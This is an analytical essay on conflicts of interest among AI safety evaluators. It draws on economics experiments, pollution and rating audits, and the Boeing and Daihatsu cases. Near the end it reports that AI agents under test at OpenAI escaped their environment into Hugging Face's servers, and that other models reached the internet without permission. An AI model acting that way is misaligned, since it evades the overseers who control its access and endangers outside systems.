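The gain *G* can come from another person, since someone else often has more to lose from a bad result than the evaluator does. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), with an employer who can't observe a worker directly and pays a supervisor to do it. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence that the employer would want and the worker would rather hide. He can conceal the evidence but can't forge it. If disclosure would cost the worker money, the worker can offer the supervisor a share of that money to report finding nothing.

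The employer can prevent the deal by rewarding the supervisor for evidence at least as generously as the worker could reward him for silence. The employer can also reduce what the worker loses when the evidence comes out, which reduces the largest bribe the worker would offer. Suppose a product team would lose 100 from a delayed launch, and favours are worth only 60% as much to the evaluator as they cost the team. The team could then offer her at most 60, so the company must offer her at least 60 for reporting the bad result. If the company cushions the team so that they lose only 50 from a delay, a reward of 30 is enough. Both methods cost the company something, even if nobody makes a corrupt deal.

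Tirole's supervisor, who can hide evidence but not forge it, resembles an evaluator who would shade a result but not fabricate one. The bribe needn't be cash, since a launch manager can offer a good word at promotion time or a place on the next project. Tirole's supervisor works for somebody who wants the truth, so the model fits a developer whose board wants accurate results and whose launch team doesn't. It fits badly if the whole company wants a rule-out, because then the evaluator's employer benefits from her silence, and the public has no reward to offer her. The model explains why such deals could be attractive, but not how often people make them.

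### Most people lie less than it pays

If people felt no guilt about shading and nobody could find out, the inequality would reduce to *G* > 0, and everyone would shade at every opportunity. *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) put people in almost that position. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and typed in the result of the first roll. A report of one to five earned that many Swiss francs, and a six earned nothing. The experimenters were not in the room, so they could not tell whether a particular student had lied, but they knew that honest reporting would give each number about 16.7% of the reports.

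Of 389 first-time participants, 35.0% claimed the maximum of 5 francs and 6.4% reported a six, which paid nothing. Nobody has a reason to lie to earn nothing, so the people who reported a six were presumably honest. Since one honest person in six should roll a six, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated the honest share at 6 × 6.4%, or about 39%. By similar reasoning, at most 22% would have claimed the maximum whatever they rolled. Many of the others lied by less than they could have, since 27.2% claimed 4 francs, far more than the one in six expected by chance. The reports did not change significantly when the payments were tripled, or when students took coins from an envelope and dropped the rest into a box so that nobody could know what each had claimed.

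As with the repeated test runs discussed earlier, the students could make several attempts. The experimenters invited them to roll as often as they liked, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but reminded them on every screen that only the first roll counted. They expected students to find it easier to report a number from a later roll than to invent one. They didn't test a version that allowed only one roll, so the experiment can't show how much the extra rolls contributed to misreporting.

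Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this type, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The size of the reward, which ranged from a few cents to $50, made almost no difference. This fits poorly with the simple inequality, in which a larger *G* should always produce more shading. The finding is somewhat reassuring, but an engineer whose shares might lose $83,000 faces a temptation over a thousand times larger than any in these studies, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds at that scale.

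Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments to find out why people hold back from lying. When they raised the chance of drawing the better of two outcomes from 10% to 60%, the estimated share of people who lied to claim it rose by almost 30 percentage points. An aversion to lying that depends only on the size of the lie, like *k*(*s* − *T*)², can't explain this, because the lie was the same size in both cases. But the claim looked less suspicious when the better outcome was more likely. People also exaggerated less when the experimenters could later see the true draw. Of the explanations tested, only those that combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest fit the results.

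This would mean that an evaluator's risk in shading a result depends on what her colleagues expect and check. If every earlier model has stayed below a threshold, nobody will be surprised to hear that the next one has too, so she can shade the result without looking dishonest. She risks more if her colleagues routinely read the raw logs.

The die-roll results may be less reassuring than they seem, for two reasons. First, participants could gain from dishonesty only by stating a false number, which is closer to fabrication than to shading. People who would refuse to lie may well be willing to choose a convenient scoring rule. Second, people may become less honest with repetition, which matters because evaluators report on one model after another. Of the 111 people who took part in the Zurich experiment at least twice, 52% claimed 4 or 5 francs the first time and 77% the second. However, Abeler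 and colleagues found across studies that repetition was associated with slightly more honest reports, so the Zurich result may not be typical.

### When somebody may check

The Zurich students could not get caught, so their experiment had no *pL*. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) added one in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*. They asked 170 students at Paderborn University to draw a card numbered from one to six and report the number. One student per session won €15 times the reported number, subject to a possible check. The chance of a check was 10% times the reported number, or 60% for a six. If a check exposed a lie, a second draw determined whether the student was penalized, with a higher chance for bigger lies. The penalty cut the prize to €7.50 times the true number.

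The experimenters had put a two on 95 of the 100 cards without telling the students. An honest student with a two would win €30. If she claimed a six, she would have a 60% chance of €90 and a 40% chance of €15, for an average of €60. Claiming a six therefore paid best for anyone who cared only about average winnings.

Protte and Mir Djawadi kept the rules for checks and penalties the same throughout, but varied whether the students knew them and whether a person or an algorithm did the checking.

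| Who checked, and what students knew | Honest | Lied partly | Claimed a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, known rules | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Algorithm, known rules | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Person, hidden rules | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Algorithm, hidden rules | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

The share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the groups, but the size of the lies did. Among those who lied to an algorithm, the average exaggeration was 2.4 points when they knew the rules and 3.7 when they didn't. A student who can't tell how the risk rises with the size of the lie has little reason to keep the lie small.

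These results show some sign of calculation. Students who described themselves as willing to take risks lied more often and by more, as you would expect if they were weighing a possible penalty. But when the rules were known, about half told the truth, giving up €30 on average, and only about one in ten chose the bet with the highest expected payoff. The groups were small, with 38 to 48 students each, and even a student who received the penalty left with some money, whereas an evaluator who loses her job is worse off than before. Still, a developer that plans to run automated checks on its evaluators' logs shouldn't assume that keeping the rules secret will make people more careful.

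### Bias in people who mean to be accurate

In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that most bad audits come from honest accountants whose judgement leans towards the client, and that deliberate fraud is rarer. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, had already made this argument without accusing auditors of corruption, and emphasised that companies hire and pay their auditors and can dismiss them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues called the process moral seduction, because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

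The claim is hard to test because someone who exaggerates on purpose and someone who is sincere but biased can submit the same report. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) also asked participants for a private judgement and paid them only for its accuracy. Someone who had exaggerated on purpose would drop the exaggeration in the private judgement.

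In the experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The buyer and seller stated what they thought it was worth, their agents endorsed or revised the estimates, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price. Each agent also gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The agents had instructions to be as impartial as they could, and would earn $3 if they came within $3 million of the estimate of a panel of finance and accounting professors, which was $14 million.

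Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. A biased private valuation could only lose the agents money, so *G* in the inequality was zero, yet the two averages differed by almost $8 million.

The experiment also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed $9, some received a payment that depended on the sale price, and some could get up to $10 of further business from their client. These differences did not significantly affect the private valuations. Agents on the fixed fee were biased too, though their pay did not depend on the price. Moore and colleagues concluded that accountability to one side had affected private beliefs more than the money had.

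This gives some support to the Anthropic employee who thought that colleagues and surroundings distort judgement more than shares do. But the sums were tiny, and with 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. A follow-up with another 112 people tested whether closeness to the client mattered. All its agents received a fixed $9. Some never met their client, some sat beside them, and some first spent a few minutes getting to know them. The private valuations again differed by role, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, but the closeness of the relationship had no significant effect, so having a side seems to have been enough to shift the agents' judgement, even without friendship.

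The agents were partly aware of their bias. In the first of these experiments, they rated how far their role had biased them at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But they underestimated the effect in dollars. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by about $0.1 million, a small fraction of the actual gaps from the experts' figure. In the follow-up, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were. An evaluator who truthfully says she has allowed for her own bias may therefore still have allowed for too little.

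Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may instead have repeated their public opinion in private to avoid contradicting themselves. They answer that working professionals would feel this pressure even more strongly. That seems fair, and it applies to an evaluator who has told a launch meeting that the model looks fine and must then write the final assessment. But this possibility does weaken the evidence that the agents really believed their figures.

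Professionals showed a smaller effect. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half to imagine that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second 21%. When the auditors had to work out their own figures, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

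Eight percentage points is a small difference, but the auditors were also under little pressure. The client was imaginary, no fee depended on the answer, and nobody had to defend a decision to anyone. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. A real client might influence auditors more, though a real regulator might push them in the other direction.

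### Telling people about the conflict

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) found that virtually every policy on such conflicts includes disclosure. A developer could disclose in each system card that the evaluators own shares, so that readers could treat the findings with caution.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. One person estimated how much money was in a jar of coins and earned more for an accurate guess. An adviser suggested a figure, but in some versions the adviser earned more if the person guessed high. Disclosing this conflict could make the advice more biased. Cain and colleagues explained that advisers felt entitled to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and that they also raised their figures because they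 expected listeners to discount them. Listeners generally did not discount them enough.

Later evidence is more mixed. In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated the same three researchers' follow-up study, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), as closely as she could. The replication site FORRT lists her attempt as successful. Like the original team, she found little or no sign that disclosure changed the estimates of the people receiving the advice or made those estimates less accurate. So, at least in this game, worse advice need not harm the person who receives it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

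Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that laboratory results on disclosure disagree, but they don't think the favourable ones carry over well to real life. They think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors with a conflict of interest usually believe their own advice, and AI evaluators may believe their own reports too.

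Inside a developer, disclosure would achieve even less. The executive who receives an evaluation already knows that the evaluator owns shares, and probably owns more, so he may not want an accurate result as the coin-jar listener did. Outside readers could learn something from a disclosure, but they would have to guess how far to adjust the finding without knowing for certain which way it was biased.

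### What a penalty can reach

A company or regulator that suspects deliberate shading can raise *p* by checking more often, or raise *L* by punishing it more severely. In the example, an expected penalty of 100 ended shading completely. But penalties deter an evaluator only if she knows she is shading. If she has convinced herself that the high score came from a faulty test and that the true score is below the threshold, she won't expect a penalty. Her conscience won't stop her either, although conscience seems to have been the main restraint on lying in the die-roll experiments.

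Moore and colleagues add that even a severe penalty may be too remote to outweigh everyday pressure. An auditor knows the client personally and sees at once how unhappy an adverse opinion makes them, while prosecution is unlikely and would come years later. Other researchers have argued that the threat of lawsuits is enough to keep auditors accurate. Moore and colleagues' experiments can't resolve this disagreement because no participant faced punishment for fraud.

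Penalties might still reduce unnoticed bias indirectly. A company that fears a fine could require its evaluators to commit to their methods in advance or have a second team repeat the test, which would constrain honest evaluators as well as dishonest ones. This works only if the penalty falls on whoever sets the procedure and covers poor methods as well as proven dishonesty.

In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the American securities regulator that only eliminating conflicts of interest would solve the problem, not better training or stronger sanctions. The valuation experiments support their doubts about sanctions more than they support any simple idea of how to eliminate a conflict. An agent on a fixed fee had no financial stake in the price but still favoured her client. Safety staff paid in cash rather than equity might favour their employer in the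 same way.

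## What has been measured in other professions that test for their paymasters?

Unlike participants in the laboratory experiments, pollution auditors, credit-rating analysts, aircraft engineers and crash testers risk losing clients or careers. People have tried to find out how this pressure affects results in each of these trades, but the quality of the evidence varies a lot. Researchers ran a large randomised experiment on pollution auditors and statistically analysed the careers of rating analysts. For Boeing and the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu, there are only staff surveys and inquiries, which can describe the pressure but can't measure its effect. Unfortunately, the Boeing engineers are the group whose position most resembles that of an evaluator at an AI developer.

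### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler fumes, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. The written rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

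Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help, and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
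- Staff from engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. Auditors knew the odds, but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A plant's emissions change from day to day, so one mismatch between an audit and a re-check proves little. But over many plants, honest readings should be too high about as often as too low. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might.

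For particles in boiler fumes, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and placed 73% of them in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of it. The re-checks put only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Economists would expect deliberate misreporting to produce this clustering just below a threshold. However, the re-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, and a falsely high reading does not help a clean client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring properly. So some auditors probably reported false readings to save work rather than to please the client.

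The pattern was similar for the other pollutants. The table combines all of them, using the last season of audits.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Smallest possible share of reported passes that were false | 34% | 8% |

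The gap shrank by about 80%. At least one in three passes was wrong under the old system, compared with about one in twelve under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This also suggests that much of the misreporting was deliberate, because a firm that can report accurately at one plant but doesn't at another in the same season presumably knows which reports are wrong.

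Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the new system got every part. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They doubt higher pay alone would have achieved much, because without re-checks an auditor could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately.

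About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit.

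The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that anyone could have guessed that independent auditors would do better than auditors whom the plants chose and paid, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works. It is fair to call the result unsurprising, but the experiment also measured how bad the old system was and showed that the same firms could do much better, which guessing couldn't have established.

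Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so officials have no say in the choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the experimenters' research network. The state did not adopt the re-checks. Four years later, officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending anyone to measure again, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, suspects that the state lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors resisted. The experiment can't show how well this reduced version works. Duflo and colleagues had warned that without re-checks, a plant could get round the fixed fee by paying the auditor on the side.

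### Analysts who may join the companies they rate

The Gujarat experiment varied the incentives of whole audit firms. Research on credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, comes closer to measuring the effect of individual incentives. Investment banks often hire the agencies' analysts and pay them much more. An analyst who hopes for such a job might rate a bank's products leniently, or might try to impress the bank with good work.

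The first possibility has some support. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left to work for firms they had rated. It compared the analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that the analysts had inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. It found no sign that they had inflated the ratings of other firms.

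Kempf (2019) found strong support for the second possibility as well. In *The Job Rating Game*, she linked the careers of 245 analysts at the agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (loans that banks bundle and sell to investors) from 2000 to 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, and she measured accuracy by how far the original rating was from the corrected one. In any given period, an average analyst had about a 7% chance of moving to a prestigious bank that sold such securities, while an analyst one standard deviation more accurate had about a 12.5% chance.

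Some analysts might be more accurate because they are more talented, not because they hope for a bank job. To separate the two explanations, Kempf looked at how the same analysts did when their chances of being hired by a bank went up, for instance because banks were expanding. She estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in those chances improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. She concluded that banning analysts from moving to banks, without changing anything else, could make ratings worse.

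But Kempf also found that rating one bank's deals generously improved an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, though generous ratings did not improve an analyst's chances with banks in general. In an earlier draft, Kempf (2017) calculated that analysts were almost four times more likely to move to a bank whose products they weren't rating, which is why she thinks the incentive to be accurate usually outweighs the incentive to do favours.

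The same distinction may explain why studies of other professions disagree. According to Kempf's review, studies of people who joined a firm they had dealt with tend to find favouritism. Patent examiners, for example, granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and stock analysts grew more optimistic about a company they were about to join and more pessimistic about others. Studies that count all moves into an industry tend to find that the industry rewards rigour. Harsher lawyers at the American securities regulator, for instance, were more likely to get jobs at private law firms.

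Analysts' chances of promotion within the agency also depended on their ratings. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter examined Moody's corporate ratings and found that the agency was more likely to promote accurate analysts, but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. An ambitious analyst could reasonably conclude that she should avoid some downgrades, even accurate ones.

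These studies do not measure bias that everyone at a firm shares. Kempf compared analysts at the same agency, so her results would not show leniency common to all of them. Her sample covers the years when inflated ratings of mortgage securities helped cause the financial crisis, and even the most accurate analyst at an over-generous agency may have been over-generous. Kempf cites other researchers who blame the inflation partly on the agencies' business model, in which the seller of a security pays for its rating. A study that compared evaluators within one AI developer would also miss any bias they all shared.

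### Boeing engineers who certify Boeing aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to review new aircraft fully. It relies on manufacturers' employees to do much of the work on its behalf (Stars and Stripes, 2021). These engineers are supposed to be independent, but the company whose aircraft they assess pays their salaries.

The arrangement attracted attention after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators obtained an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when the company was developing the aircraft. The survey came from an individual, and Boeing had not included it in the documents it formally handed over. About one in three employees who responded had felt "potential undue pressure" from managers over safety approvals, according to Bloomberg's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.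 Fortune (2019) put the figure at 29% of engineers. The survey covered staff working on several airliners, not just the MAX.

The FAA did its own survey between May and July 2021, in which 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence (Aviación al Día, 2021). The two surveys probably asked different questions of different groups, so they can't show whether the pressure had grown, but they give no sign that it had gone away. Boeing replied that it took the matter seriously and was working to protect the engineers' independence. An expert panel that later reviewed the company credited it with changing who managed these engineers, which had reduced the opportunities for interference, according to The Air Current. But staff in all kinds of roles doubted that Boeing's wider safety programme would last.

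Neither survey measured whether anyone approved something they shouldn't have. The 35% would include an engineer who felt pressure and resisted it, but not one who felt no pressure because she had come to share her manager's view. The agents in the valuation experiments considerably underestimated their own bias, so the surveys could have missed many such engineers. The surveys also had no comparison group of engineers doing the same work directly for the FAA.

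It is therefore hard to say how much the pressure contributed to the crashes. In a letter quoted by Claims Journal (2020), members of Congress wrote that problems with the delegation system had played "key contributing roles", and mentioned two FAA investigations into possible pressure on the authorised staff. The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after receiving about 600,000 pages of records and conducting about two dozen official interviews. They blamed a series of faulty technical assumptions by engineers, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and very weak supervision by the FAA. Pressure on individual certifiers was one problem among many. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations,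 which the committee took as proof that the regulations were flawed.

Pressure also continued higher up. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the committee criticised the FAA for deciding in Boeing's favour against its own inspectors' recommendations. An inspector's honest finding doesn't help much if someone more senior can overrule it.

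A Senate Commerce Committee document describes an even more direct conflict. Kucera had to test General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf while also being responsible for preparing the same engines to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". Some AI evaluators could be in a similar position if the team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests also tests whether it refuses them.

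### The Daihatsu crash tests

In April 2023, after a whistleblower's report, Toyota's small-car subsidiary Daihatsu admitted to cheating in side-collision tests and appointed an independent committee to investigate. In December, the committee reported 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines (Toyota, *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications*, 2023). Daihatsu stopped shipping all the models it was producing.

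The irregularities included false reports about headrest impact tests and the speeds of some tests, according to Claims Journal (2023). The oldest case dated from 1989, and cases became much more common after 2014. Most of this was fabrication in the sense used here, since staff reported things that had not happened.

The committee put much of the blame on "an excessively tight and rigid development schedule", according to AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*. Each crash test destroys a car, so staff were under intense pressure to pass on the first attempt and save money. Kaiami said the attitude was that no failure could be forgiven. The incentive he described was fear of being responsible for a failure that would delay everyone else, and it had little to do with bonuses or shares.

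CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* quotes Kaiami comparing the workplace to a black box, where pressure kept people from reporting problems to their superiors. eNCA's *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests* reports that the committee also said managers lacked expertise and nobody would have detected an irregularity. These conditions probably reinforced each other. A manager who doesn't understand crash tests can't see that a schedule is impossible, and has no reason to change it if staff keep producing passes.

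Kaiami blamed management, but not the parent company. He thought Daihatsu had been trying to meet expectations it had set for itself.

An inquiry like this is limited as evidence about causes. Staff who have admitted to cheating have a reason to blame their deadlines. The committee had no similar carmaker with relaxed deadlines to compare Daihatsu with, and we can't convert the 174 irregularities into a rate without knowing how many tests the company ran. The increase after 2014 could be partly an illusion if older records were missing and older employees had left. The inquiry does show that false safety results can go uncorrected for decades in a large company whose products are on public roads. Toyota and Daihatsu said they knew of no accidents caused by the falsified tests, which may help explain why nobody outside noticed.

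### How well the comparison holds

The concentration of particles in smoke does not depend on what an auditor writes down. Some AI safety results are similar, such as the number of practice break-ins a model completes. Others are judgements, such as the staff survey Anthropic mainly relied on to rule out AI R&D-4 capability in Claude Opus 4.6. A second team could repeat the survey, but it would only collect more opinions, and honest experts could disagree.

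Honest disagreement makes bias much harder to detect. Suppose an outside reviewer would disagree with an honest in-house evaluator in 30% of cases, and would be stricter in half of those and more lenient in the other half. Ten cases would produce about three disagreements, and the outsider would be stricter in all three by chance one time in eight. Being stricter in five out of five would be more persuasive, since the probability is one in 32, but five disagreements would take about 17 reviews. AI developers publish far fewer comparable judgements than the more than 1,100 pairs of readings that Duflo and colleagues had.

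Kempf's results also depend on being able to check the ratings against what happened later. Moody's corrected its ratings, and borrowers either paid or didn't, so banks could see which analysts had been right. She notes that this is harder with judges or regulators, because nobody knows the right level of harshness, and a firm that hires a lenient one may be rewarding either skill or bias. A rule-out is often hard to check too, because if no one builds a weapon with the model, the evaluator may have been right, or no one may have tried. Outsiders sometimes discover after release that a model can do more than its developer reported, which could give evaluators a reputation for accuracy or carelessness. But a system card rarely makes clear who made the judgement, so it would mostly affect the company's reputation.

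AI evaluators also differ from the Gujarat auditors in what they would have to do to mislead. The auditors had a fixed list of pollutants, a standard procedure and a legal limit they couldn't change, so they had to write down a false number to turn a fail into a pass. AI evaluators can shade a result without a false number, which could make misleading results more common in AI than in Gujarat. On the other hand, the old audits were cheap and almost unsupervised, and AI evaluators at least run their tests. So the figure of one false pass in three shouldn't be applied to system cards.

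For the same reason, repeating a test would catch less in AI than it did in Gujarat. The colleges there used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, which was enough because the procedures were sound and only the reports were false. If an evaluator has used weak elicitation, a second team that follows her instructions will get the same low score, so the second team has to be free to use stronger elicitation. Someone who repeated Anthropic's kernel test with the standard scaffold would presumably not have learned how much better the model did with the experimental one.

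In other respects, AI models are much easier to retest than cars or factories. A crash test destroys the car, and the Gujarat colleges usually arrived days after the auditor, when the plant might have been burning different fuel. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model and let another team run it on the same tasks a year later. This mainly takes computing power and staff time. Trials with human participants are an exception, since repeating one of Anthropic's biology trials would take a new group of people with expert training several days.

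All of this assumes that the second team gets access. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines one form of access, in which an outside body checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance, but warn that reviewers could leak secrets and that employees might censor themselves. Staff may also tell a reviewer things they have kept from senior management, and the Daihatsu testers seem to have needed that chance. The most limited version they suggest would rely on documents such as organisation charts and published policies. A reviewer with that level of access would probably have approved of the old audit system in Gujarat, because its written rules were strict.

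## What is known about pressure on safety testing inside AI companies?

No one has run an experiment like the one in Gujarat at AI companies. The evidence consists of press reports, posts by former employees, a lawsuit and a small interview study, and most of it concerns OpenAI. It includes separate allegations that are easy to confuse, namely that a company cut the time for testing, overruled a warning, punished a critic or changed a result. There is reasonable evidence for the first two, and for one policy under which critics could lose money. There is very little evidence that anyone changed a result, and no reported case proves that an evaluator altered a safety result for personal gain.

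### Less time for testing

OpenAI released its model GPT-4o in May 2024. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that safety staff had felt pressed to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in one week, to meet a launch date the company's leaders had set. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises the Post's report, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The summary mentions no documents.

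OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed representative of the team responsible for these risks said the team had completed all the tests, but on a compressed schedule, and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The two sides largely agree that the schedule was compressed but disagree about whether this harmed the work. OpenAI also held back GPT-4o's voice feature for further safety tests, so testing could still delay part of a product.

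In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. An anonymous current tester called this reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The only critic City AM names is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. OpenAI said it still prioritized safety, through automated tools and tests on nearly finished models.

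*Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who report problems at AI companies, says the story had eight sources, including a tester of OpenAI's o3 model. Testers said that during an earlier six-month test they had found dangerous capabilities only after two months. If that is right, a one-week test of the same model would have missed those capabilities and given a reassuring result, even if nobody distorted the findings. The executive who set the short deadline may be the one who benefits from it, while the evaluators honestly report what they had time to find.

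OpenAI's reply is partly persuasive, because software can run in hours a test that once took people weeks. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. It helps less with finding dangers nobody had thought to test for, which is probably what the extra months were useful for. Neither story includes results from both a short and a long test of the same model, so we can't tell whether more time would have changed OpenAI's conclusions.

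Safety staff have complained about computing power as well as time. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that his team struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI closed the team and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. Leike's complaint is more persuasive than most because he put his name to it, but his team did long-term research and didn't decide whether models were safe to release.

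### Warnings that executives set aside

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned senior executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The New York Times later reported this in an article that DT Next republished.

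The employees were anonymous because they weren't authorised to speak, but the Times had seen messages containing their warnings. The claim that OpenAI added no safeguards afterwards comes from the employees. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took all such concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had slowed some of its development. But he accepted that it needed to improve its security faster. The Times disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright.

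This is the best-documented case of an overruled warning about testing, and the stated reason for overruling it was the release date. The warning was about how OpenAI supervised its tests, and nobody has said that the executives asked for a different result. But poor supervision can make a result wrong, because an evaluator who doesn't know that a model went online can't be sure what its score means. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found other times when models had reached the internet without permission and nobody had noticed.

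The case may look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and a reporter looking for one after an accident will probably find one that came true. To judge how careless the executives were, we would need to know how many similar warnings they received and how many they acted on. They acted on at least one shortly before the Times published its report, when OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. But the company was by then at the centre of an international scandal, so this is weak evidence of how it treats warnings at other times.

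More than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X told the Washington Post that safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the companies' AI tools could help people make sexual images of children. The former employees also shared internal documents. According to AIWI's summary, xAI had only two or three safety staff for most of 2025.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people, the largest group of sources so far. They described debates inside the two companies about unreleased models, which many employees no longer believed anyone could release safely. Staff with direct knowledge said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Axios names none of its sources and cites no internal documents.

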